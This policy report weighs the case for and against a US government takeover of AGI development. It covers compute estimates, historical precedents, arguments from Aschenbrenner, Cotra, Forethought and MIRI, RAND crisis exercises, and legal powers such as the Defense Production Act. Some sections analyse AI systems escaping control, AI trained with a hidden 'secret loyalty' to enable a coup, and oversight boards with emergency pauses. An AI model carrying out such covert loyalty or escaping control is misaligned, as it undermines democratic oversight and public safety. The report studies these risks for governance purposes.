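The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine a project started by the US government that pools the private sector's AI chips and spends a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. Matching the Manhattan Project's share would take about $122 billion a year. The upper figure of $244 billion is based on NASA's whole budget during Apollo, which was about 0.8 per cent of GDP.

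They then work out how much computing that upper figure would buy over three years. They assume that 80 per cent of the money goes on hardware and that each year's chips offer 1.3 times as much computing per dollar as the last. In terms of the chips available in 2025, the project would have

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $780 billion

worth of hardware. If those chips ran for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. As a check, Berg and Ho projected how many Nvidia AI chips the United States would have if sales kept growing, and got about 3 × 10²⁹. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

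A training run of that size on one site would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much power. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the 1950 Defense Production Act would let officials have the project's orders filled first.

They made this estimate in July 2025, and the four companies plan to spend about three times its upper budget in 2026. But the companies divide that money between rival projects and paying customers, so a government could add more by pooling their chips than by spending more. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. That extra year would be very valuable to a country with a seven-month lead.

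The gain could easily be smaller. Berg and Ho warn that developers have to run a series of experiments one after another before they can trust a much larger training run, even if they have more chips. A war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for such a project, could cut off the supply of chips. Merging rival companies would also take time and remove the competition that now drives their researchers. Nobody knows whether 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power is enough for AGI.

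### When would a crash programme work?

Extra money speeds up a project only when people know how to spend it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 scientists had divided the task into problems that separate teams could attack at the same time, such as separating uranium and shaping explosives. Levin and Maas say such a field has a large "surface area". Their term "runway" refers to the stage at which a huge engineering effort could finish the job within a few years.

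They suggest six signs that AGI has reached the runway. Researchers would agree on a list of smaller problems that add up to AGI, and could estimate how much progress a given amount of money, data or computing would produce. Progress would depend more on equipment than on rare insights. Researchers could try several approaches in parallel, and experiments would give quick results. Finally, companies and governments would start to act as if they knew AGI was within reach, for example by raising far more money or suddenly making AI research more secret.

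In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field was probably still approaching the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. They estimated that a state "sprint" would cost roughly $80 billion a year, which they considered beyond the private sector's means, but four companies now plan to spend nine times that.

Two of the six signs have become much stronger, because AI development now depends heavily on equipment and companies are raising enormous sums for it. But the companies may be spending so much because AI sells well, which does not require a known route to AGI. Researchers still do not agree on which problems remain. The Pentagon's research agency has misjudged the feasibility of AGI before. From 1983 to 1993 it spent about $100 million a year on a programme to build something close to AGI, long before anyone knew how.

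Levin and Maas also thought a sprint would need ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. Ten times what the four companies plan to spend would be nearly a quarter of American GDP, and ten times the average company's share would be about 6 per cent. Governments spend on that scale only for a major war or something they consider equally serious. If the runway exists, private companies may already be well along it, and a government that wanted to speed them up would do better to remove obstacles or pool the companies' resources than to start a separate project.

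Levin and Maas worry most about governments suddenly changing their minds. While AGI seems far off, governments have little to lose by cooperating. But once one decides it could sprint to AGI, it will assume its rival could too, and may start at once even if it is unsure that a sprint would succeed.

### Other precedents

The Manhattan Project is only one of several ways in which the US government has obtained a technology it badly wanted.

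| Case | Who paid | Who owned it | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The Army | The government | The Army, through contractors |
| B-29 bomber | The Army | The Army owned the aircraft and several factories; Boeing and the other builders stayed private | The Army set the orders; companies designed and built the aircraft |
| Apollo | NASA | NASA owned the spacecraft; suppliers stayed private | NASA |
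| Railways, 1917–20 | Passengers and shippers, with the Treasury covering losses | Shareholders | A new federal agency |
| Radio, 1917–20 | Mainly the Navy | Companies, though the Navy bought many stations | The Navy |
| Operation Warp Speed (Covid-19 vaccines) | The government and the companies | The companies | Companies developed the vaccines; officials chose which to back and helped with supplies |
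| Electricity | Investors and customers | Mostly private companies | The companies, under regulation |
| Computing | Companies, with much early military money | Private companies | The companies |

During the Second World War, the US government directed a huge and urgent weapons programme without taking over the firm that knew how to build the weapon. The B-29 bomber programme cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb programme, and the Army ordered hundreds of the planes before the first one had flown. Boeing, which designed the plane, remained a private company and went on to build airliners.

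In each case where the government did more than regulate or buy, its leaders believed they faced an emergency. A world war prompted four of the programmes, Soviet success in space prompted Apollo, and a pandemic prompted Warp Speed. The government owned the result when it was the only customer, as with the bomb and the Moon landings. When civilians were customers too, its control was usually looser or did not last. After the First World War, for example, the Navy wanted to keep its control of radio, but Congress refused. Because there are only eight cases, all American, and several of the conditions occurred together, we cannot tell which condition mattered most.

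AI has private money, private expertise and a vast civilian market, so it looks more like electricity or computing than the atomic bomb. A reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that the post's examples of electricity, aerospace and the Internet had no choke point. A country must enrich uranium or produce plutonium to make a bomb, so a state that controls those steps controls the weapon. The reader thinks that the giant computer clusters and secret algorithms behind AI could also be choke points. If so, a government could take control of AI more easily than of electricity. But it could also use a choke point to regulate companies, for example by licensing the largest clusters, without running the research itself.

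In a war, the federal takeover of the US railways in 1917 may be a closer precedent for AGI than the Manhattan Project. The country had plenty of track and trains, but competing companies could not coordinate them, and freight piled up on the way to the ports. President Woodrow Wilson put the railways under one federal administrator that December and guaranteed the owners an income. The government returned the railways to their owners in March 1920. A president who wanted to pool the country's AI chips in an emergency would face a similar problem, because most of the chips would already be in place and rival companies would control them.

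## Why would a government take over AGI development, and why might it not?

Predicting that a government will take over AGI development is different from thinking that it should, and a person can believe either one without the other. In the chapter of Situational Awareness on what he calls "The Project", Leopold Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is a prediction. But most of the chapter explains why the United States needs a government project, which does not show that there will be one, because governments do not always do what they need to do.

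### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and an intelligence explosion would be under way by 2028 or 2029.

He bases his picture of how Washington might change its mind on the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10 per cent of GDP. With AI, he thinks the shock might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American laboratories.

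The Covid-19 pandemic is good evidence that Congress can spend enormous sums quickly when it is frightened. It is weaker evidence that the government would take over AGI development, because the government let companies develop and own the vaccines.

Aschenbrenner thinks the army might employ the researchers, but he considers it more likely that the companies will work for the Defense Department, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or that the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud computing companies will form a joint venture. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would supply the money and some oversight. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses.

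Under this report's definitions, that would be a state-led project without nationalisation. Aschenbrenner calls the arrangement unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may make parts of nuclear weapons but never hold a complete one.

### The case for state control

**Command.** Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments. The head of a company that controlled a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need employees to help if AI had already replaced most of them.

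He accepts that governments can also abuse power. The American military could already seize control of the country, but laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain it. He trusts these old restraints more than the governance arrangements of AI companies, which he says collapsed when first tested. He is probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. However, a perfectly obedient AGI would weaken the restraints on the military as well.

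**Espionage.** Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably can't protect its models if China's intelligence services make stealing them their top priority. The company would need American intelligence agencies to vet and constantly monitor researchers, limit their freedom to leave, and guard the data centres. He thinks this alone makes a government project necessary.

**Safety decisions under pressure.** Competing companies may not slow down when they should. Aschenbrenner imagines developers who want to delay their next training run by three months because alignment tests of a new system gave ambiguous results. They then learn that China has stolen the current model and started its own intelligence explosion. He doubts that ordinary regulation could cope with such decisions when the situation changes every week. He isn't confident that a government project would handle them competently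 either, but he thinks companies would do worse.

Having fewer projects might also reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose that each project has a 5 per cent chance of building an AGI that escapes control. If there are four projects and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

or 19 per cent. The real difference would probably be smaller, because companies train their systems in similar ways and may all make the same mistake, or all avoid it. A single state project would also lose this advantage if haste made it much more dangerous than any of the companies it replaced.

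A government might merge the companies' AGI projects to extend its lead over rivals, since a merged project could use every available chip and the best researchers from all the companies. It could also use some of that lead for safety work without the risk of an American competitor overtaking it. Aschenbrenner would like allies to join on terms similar to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent.

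He wants the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, because it takes time to improve security and merge companies. If officials wait for proof, the most important secrets may already have been stolen.

### Why might a government stop short of a takeover?

Someone could accept all of Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology and still doubt that the government will take over its development. Armed forces depend completely on electricity, steel and computers, but they buy them from private industry. They keep secret only the last few steps that turn these things into weapons, and knowing how a power station works doesn't help a spy build a stealth bomber.

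AGI might be a similar general-purpose input. A defence ministry could pay a company for access to its model, then combine the model with classified data, plans and equipment. Only the combination would have to be secret, and the company could keep serving its other customers.

This argument works better for logistics or weapons research than for hacking, because a thief who stole a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would need little else to make it dangerous. Buying access also leaves the developer free to refuse some orders, which a government may not tolerate once it depends on the system for its defence.

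A takeover could drive away the people and capital that make American AI companies strong. If four American technology companies responded by cutting half of the $725 billion they planned to invest in 2026, the government would need more than $360 billion a year to replace it. That is about 1.2 per cent of GDP, or three times the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year.

After a government takeover, researchers might resign rather than work under constant surveillance. Some of the best laboratories belong to much larger companies that use their models throughout the business, so a government could not easily take over the laboratory without harming the company. Many American politicians believe that private competition is why their country leads in AI, and they would need to change their minds before ending it.

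A joint venture would reduce these problems without removing them. Shareholders would keep their shares, but would continue investing only if they expected to keep enough of the profits.

A government could also increase its power over AI companies gradually, in what some researchers call soft nationalisation. It might begin by demanding safety reports, then station officials inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Later it might require companies to get its approval for large training runs or certain customers, and eventually choose some of their directors. It would add measures as new security worries arose, as far as the law allowed, and take ownership only if everything else had failed.

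This forecast is more plausible than a sudden takeover because each step costs less and meets less resistance. But it is hard to disprove, since almost any new rule could count as a step. A better test of government control is who makes the final decision to train, release or withhold a model. If officials do, the company is still private mainly in that its shareholders own it.

Soft nationalisation could end up resembling Aschenbrenner's joint venture. The main difference would be that several closely supervised companies could still compete with each other, while the companies in his joint venture would merge into a single project.

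### Could a company overpower the state?

If the government did too little, a company might become more powerful than the government. Cotra argues that as AI gets better at hacking, fraud and propaganda, people will need AI to protect themselves. That works as long as their AI is about as good as the attackers'. But in an intelligence explosion, she argues, the leading company's AI might become so much better than anyone else's that people could defend against it only by using that company's AI.

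She describes two ways the company could turn this into power. First, it could sell its AI to the police and armed forces until they depended on it completely. If it had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, this would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Second, it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to invent weapons that threatened the US military.

The second route requires factories, which AI companies don't have, and the government could cut off the company's electricity or arrest its managers before the weapons were ready. The first route is easier because the customers would supply the forces. The first route also gives a government that only buys AGI a reason to worry about what it is buying.

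One solution would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange, and that a close race would leave the companies less time for safety. She is more interested in two legal requirements, which outsiders would have to verify. A company would have to sell any model it used internally, so that it could not keep a much better one for itself. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this.

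The first requirement conflicts with the aim of keeping a lead over China. Foreign companies could learn from any model on sale by distilling it, and criminals could try to misuse it. A government would have to decide whether it feared its foreign rivals more than the domestic company.

One reader of Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. He expects the president and his officials to gain a lot of control over what AI systems are trained to value, which also worries him.

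### Could a state project give a few officials the same power?

The strongest objection to a single project is that the danger Cotra describes could then come from the White House instead of a chief executive. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that centralisation would make a coup more likely.

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. In an AI-enabled coup, the plotters would replace many of those people with AI systems. They would need systems that obeyed them and that nobody else could match.

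Forethought expects a single project to make both conditions easier to meet. No Western competitor would have similar systems, and the project would not have to sell its best models to keep customers. Its leaders could also give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person. With several companies, each would have experts able to recognise a secret loyalty in a competitor's product and a reason to expose it. With a single project, most of those experts would work for the leaders they would need to expose.

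The project would probably also be close to the president. The government has limited attention, so it would be more deeply involved in one project than in each of five. That would give the project access to the state's other resources and make the project and the government less independent of each other.

People outside the project would lose power even without a coup, because they would have worse AI. Competition makes companies sell better products sooner and more cheaply. A single project could imitate this by letting private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a company that stops serving customers goes out of business, while a government that cancels this arrangement loses much less.

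Both sides want checks on whoever controls AGI. Aschenbrenner relies on the constitution, courts and elected officials, while Forethought wants other organisations to have powerful AI as well. The constitutional checks have lasted over two centuries, but they have never had to restrain a leader whose forces could operate without people. Forethought's preferred checks would fail if one company got far enough ahead, as Cotra fears. An intelligence explosion would therefore weaken the case for leaving development to several companies, but it would also make a single project more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

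### One project or several?

A merger would end the race between American companies, but it might intensify the race with China. Forethought points out that a longer American lead would leave more time for caution, so faster progress in the United States could make the final stage safer. But China might respond to a merger by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan.

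Suppose that the American lead is seven months and that pooling the country's chips brings progress forward by 12 months, roughly what Berg and Ho estimated. If reorganisation costs *m* months and China's reaction gains it *c* months, the new lead is

7 + 12 − *m* − *c*

months. If the merger takes six months of work away from research and China speeds up by eight, the lead falls to five months, and the merger has made it shorter. Those two figures are invented, but Forethought thinks the real effect could go either way. It also warns that a government which had justified a takeover by the need to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, even with time to spare.

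A single AGI project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them with. But it would also be a more attractive target, and enemies might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation would do more to stop terrorists and minor states from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. Forethought also thinks the government could in principle protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone makes a government project necessary is too strong.

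**Is a single project inevitable?** Some people think the rising cost of training AI will eventually leave room for only one developer. Forethought replies with a simple economic argument. If the market for AGI brings in revenue *R*, each project costs *C*, and the projects share the revenue equally, then the market can support *n* projects as long as

*R* / *n* ≥ *C*

If total revenue were $1 trillion and each project cost $300 billion, three projects could cover their costs. Competition would lower prices and therefore revenue, so the number might be smaller. But high costs alone do not mean that only one project can survive, and competition law discourages monopolies.

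Others expect one project to win because it will improve itself until no one can catch up. Forethought takes this danger seriously but thinks governments could prevent it. For example, they could keep competitors from falling too far behind by requiring the leader to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. But this requirement would also put copies of very powerful models in more places, giving spies more chances to steal them.

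Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. It stresses that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good, and lists several ways its own view could be wrong, in particular that securing several companies at once might prove impossible. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

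### Would a national project be too dangerous to try?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) object to a US national project for the more basic reason that it would probably fail, though they think the US government is likely to try one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has long warned about losing control of AI.

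They list seven ways the project could fail. China might overtake it, terrorists might obtain dangerous AI, or the project might provoke a war. Hardware or software limits might stop progress. The AI might be misaligned, or it might be controllable but unable to overcome nuclear deterrence. Somebody might also use it to seize power at home. If the project had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each failure, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of avoiding all seven.

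They also compare the level of each main risk in four possible futures. They use "lock-in" to mean harmful values or conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
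| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, but they show where MIRI disagrees with Forethought. Barnett and Scher do not think private development is much safer. They think it would alarm China less but spread dangerous models more widely, and they doubt that having several companies would do much to keep power dispersed. AI could still lead to enormous economic inequality, and someone with powerful AI could use extortion to gain control.

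They want governments to build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use them until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which might take decades. Most of their case depends on the belief that superintelligence will be misaligned by default. Someone who expects alignment to be easy would see a much lower risk of losing control in both of the first two futures, and might choose between them by comparing the risks of war, misuse and dictatorship.

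Even Barnett and Scher see some benefits in centralisation. It would limit access to dangerous models, and one project would be easier to stop than several. They suggest that a national project could later switch to developing the technology needed to enforce an international halt. But its leaders would have to notice the danger in time and give up a race they had promised to win.

### Could good rules make a single project safe?

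In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to consider how to reduce the risks if the United States centralises AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should.

Her most important proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a new model or to give an existing one more permissions. Before each new stage, the researchers would have to make a positive case that it was safe. Leaders and technical staff could both start an emergency pause.

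The board would need to hear about problems quickly to do its job. Hastings-Woodhouse wants researchers to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed danger list, and whenever effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips, rises by a set amount. At the time she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

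For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A separate channel would let researchers object to a decision anonymously, through someone who would argue their case.

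She also proposes separate teams to audit the project, estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and track foreign rivals' progress. The project would prepare plans for specific crises, including stolen weights, a threat of military attack, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. It would also develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the United States decided that building AGI quickly was too dangerous.

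These rules would help an honest government avoid mistakes but would offer less protection against a dishonest one. A president could appoint loyal board members, ignore the board or ask Congress to change the law. Forethought has not seen any plan that seems robust enough, and doubts that written rules would stop a project that had already become immensely powerful. It suggests limiting the project itself. For example, the project could train and test the basic models but be required to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would then have the knowledge and the means to resist it.

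### What would American officials do?

The best evidence on how beliefs about AGI might affect government decisions comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. According to RAND, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security advisor leads the discussion. The participants work out what the crisis means, consider options from their staffs and recommend a response.

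Each exercise lasts about two hours. According to Girven, a member of the RAND team, the organisers had run 52 of them by October 2025, using nine scenarios and involving policymakers, researchers and people from industry. These exercises totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 participants in each. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

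Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. First, participants learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

The participants who believed in a first-mover advantage therefore wanted a more aggressive response, and they gave more serious thought to measures that would help American AI development but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

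An aggressive government response could be closer to a partnership with AI companies than to nationalisation. Participants often wanted the government to invest capital and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and the companies.

Participants could not easily check the claims their decisions depended on. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI, and they disagreed about what AGI was. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the lead would give a lasting advantage. In a real crisis, officials who could not find this out themselves might rely on the word of the company asking for help, which would have an obvious interest in the answer.

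These results support the idea that belief in a decisive advantage makes governments act more forcefully, but do not prove it. The organisers did not assign beliefs at random, so people who were already hawkish about China may have been more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend aggressive action. Six runs with about 13 people each would involve only about 80 participants, none of whom had to face voters, shareholders or a Chinese response. Girven says the aim is to prepare people for a crisis, not to predict what they will do.

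*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten other exercises in the series, in which 119 participants responded to the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Governments may first confront advanced AI in a disaster of that kind rather than in a race, and they might then restrict companies instead of helping them go faster.

### Which beliefs favour which form of development?

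In a RAND model of the race to build AGI, a country decides whether to speed up by weighing the benefit it expects from being first against the risks it sees, such as an AGI that escapes control. Beliefs about the benefit and the risks also affect who should build AGI. If the state expects the advantage to come gradually, it can leave the work to companies and buy what it needs, but if it expects a decisive advantage, it has a strong reason to control development. In that case, doubts about alignment favour a project that can stop, or no project.

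The length of the lead matters most to people who expect a decisive advantage. A country with a long lead could lose months to merging companies and still be ahead. If the lead were short, a rival might overtake it during the merger, so it might do better to protect the companies and give them priority for chips and electricity. Frelinger and Mueller would also build resilience against attack in every case, because they consider an all-out race for a first-mover advantage a serious danger to the United States itself.

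If a country's lead is short and alignment is doubtful, it has little time to solve alignment alone. It might then prefer a verified halt or a joint project with its rivals. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments could build AGI together and whether they should.

The table shows which form of development each combination of beliefs seems to favour. In any row, fear of a coup by officials would be a reason to prefer several projects, and fear of a company becoming too powerful would be a reason to prefer more state control.

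| Advantage | Lead | Alignment | Form of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Long | Reliable | A state-led project or joint venture |
| Decisive | Long | Doubtful | A single project that an independent board can stop |
| Decisive | Short | Reliable | Separate companies, with state security, contracts and priority for chips |
| Decisive | Short | Doubtful | A verified international halt, or a project shared with rivals |
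| Gradual | Long or short | Reliable | Private companies, with the state as a customer |
| Gradual | Long or short | Doubtful | Private companies under licences and inspections |

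## By what means could a government take control?

American law gives the president many ways to influence an AI company but hardly any way to take one over. The weakest measures usually need only an official's signature, while the strongest need a new law, more than a trillion dollars, or both.

### Contracts and security rules

A government can start by becoming an important customer. US law lets federal departments set conditions on what they buy, and the Pentagon can skip many of the usual procurement rules when it pays for prototypes. It might ask for a special version of a model or the right to inspect how a company trains it, but the company can turn the contract down. In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, so its requirements shaped the whole industry. AI companies have many other customers, which makes them harder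 to influence this way.

A company that wants classified government work must also accept security rules. Under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush set up by executive order in 1993, officials inspect the company's buildings, vet staff who will handle classified information and limit the influence of foreign owners. For example, the British arms company BAE Systems runs its American subsidiary under an agreement that keeps some of the subsidiary's secrets from the parent company. The rules protect classified information, which does not normally include a company's model weights. If the government extended the rules to an AI laboratory's main research, the laboratory would have to exclude many of its foreign researchers, because normally only US citizens can get a security clearance.

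### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and presidents still use it to direct industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain, which are Title I on orders to companies, Title III on financial support, and Title VII on various other powers.

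Under Title I, the government can put its orders ahead of everyone else's by giving them one of two ratings. A DO order takes priority over ordinary orders, and a DX order takes priority over both. Only the defence secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating for a military programme. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Suppose a company can supply 100,000 AI chips in a quarter, and has DX orders for 30,000, DO orders for 50,000 and ordinary orders for 60,000. The rated orders take 80,000 chips, so the ordinary customers get 20,000 and wait for the other 40,000.

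In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates used DX, the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, to get thousands of MRAPs (armoured vehicles that protect troops from roadside bombs) to Iraq quickly. The government can use Title I of the Act for power as well as chips, because Congress has made energy a strategic material, according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025). In January 2001 Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a Californian utility close to bankruptcy.

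A priority order doesn't create more chips or bind chip factories in Taiwan. But Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which might allow him to pool the country's AI chips. He must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have barely used it since, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let a president use it.

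Title III of the Defense Production Act pays for new production through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has offered up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The Act's fund can carry over at most $750 million from year to year, about a thousandth of what the four biggest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The Pentagon has asked for about $30 billion for 2027, but that includes large sums for chemicals, minerals and munitions. Title III would probably be most useful for things that money alone can't quickly buy, such as a connection to the power grid.

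Under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, the government can demand information from companies. It can also let competitors plan together for national defence, with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI companies could use it to coordinate their security, or perhaps to share chips, without merging, but the agreements are voluntary.

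Most of these powers are temporary. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them in a stopgap spending law. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 11 December, and The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the law on 2 September. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the Act lapsed between October 1990 and August 1991, a period that includes the whole Gulf War. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would renew the Act for five years but let a president use the priority powers only after an official declaration of a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.

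### Controls on exports, investment and secrets

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing such knowledge with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. In October 2022 the department used these powers to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

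Export controls do not stop Americans from using a model in the United States, but they can seriously harm the company that makes it. After the government imposed one on Anthropic in June 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) warned that the government could shut the company down. A software firm then sued because its Canadian developers had lost access to an Anthropic model. According to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, the firm argues that no existing export classification covers a model that stays on its owner's computers. If the courts agree, the government would need a new rule before it could stop foreigners from using American models over the internet.

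Foreign investment falls under another part of the Defense Production Act. A committee of government departments reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The president can block or reverse those that threaten national security, but has no such power over deals between Americans. In 2018 Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor from publishing or discussing an invention described in a patent application. In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on a computer scientist's encryption device and on a voice scrambler, but withdrew both after public protests. AI companies can avoid such orders by not applying for patents. The law on nuclear weapons is much stricter, because information about their design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Congress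 has passed no similar law for AI.

### Shares in the company

The US government has no general legal power to buy shares in any company it chooses, so Congress must authorise and fund each kind of purchase. In 2009 the Treasury used a law for rescuing the financial system to take about 61 per cent of General Motors, and it sold its last shares in 2013. Before it owned any shares, the government was able to force out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, because the company needed its loans. The government might have as much influence over an AI company that ran out of private money.

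A small stake would give the government little control by itself. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions a 5 per cent stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed with the government. Kalash proposes holding such shares in a separate public fund with few or no voting rights. He also warns that a government may be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns or enforce competition law against it. A stake could therefore leave the state with less power over the company than it had as only a regulator.

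### Could the government make a company supply or retrain a model?

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract. The Trump administration threatened to use this power against Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to allow some military uses of Claude, but apparently dropped the idea within days. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) says that whether the government could legally use the power this way depends on what it demands.

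The government might demand the existing model without the company's restrictions on how customers may use it. It could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights would not change. The company could reply that it sells no unrestricted version, so the government is asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks either side could win, but that the Act's very broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

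An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend. Some government agencies think they can make a company supply things it doesn't normally make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. The regulations also normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The government could still argue that retraining is a service under the Act, which defines services to include the development of critical technology.

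The closest precedent may be Trump's March 2020 order telling officials to make General Motors accept a contract for ventilators. The company didn't normally make ventilators, but it was already preparing to, so it had no reason to challenge the order in court. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests. The government would have a better case under the Defense Production Act, because the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law. But an AI company could also claim that the First Amendment protects its training choices as speech, a question the courts have not settled.

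The government could instead demand a copy of the weights and do the retraining itself. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell the weights of their best models, so they could again argue that the weights would be a new product. The government would also need people who knew how to retrain the model without damaging it.

A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act risks a fine of $10,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI, but its managers could go to prison for up to a year. Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. He adds that the threat alone may persuade the company to give in, in which case the government would not need to win in court.

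### Youngstown and the seizure of companies

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to close most of America's steel mills. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills. The companies' managers kept running them, now on the government's behalf, and the companies sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president could seize the mills only if Congress or the Constitution gave him the power, and that neither did. Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected a general power to seize factories during labour disputes.

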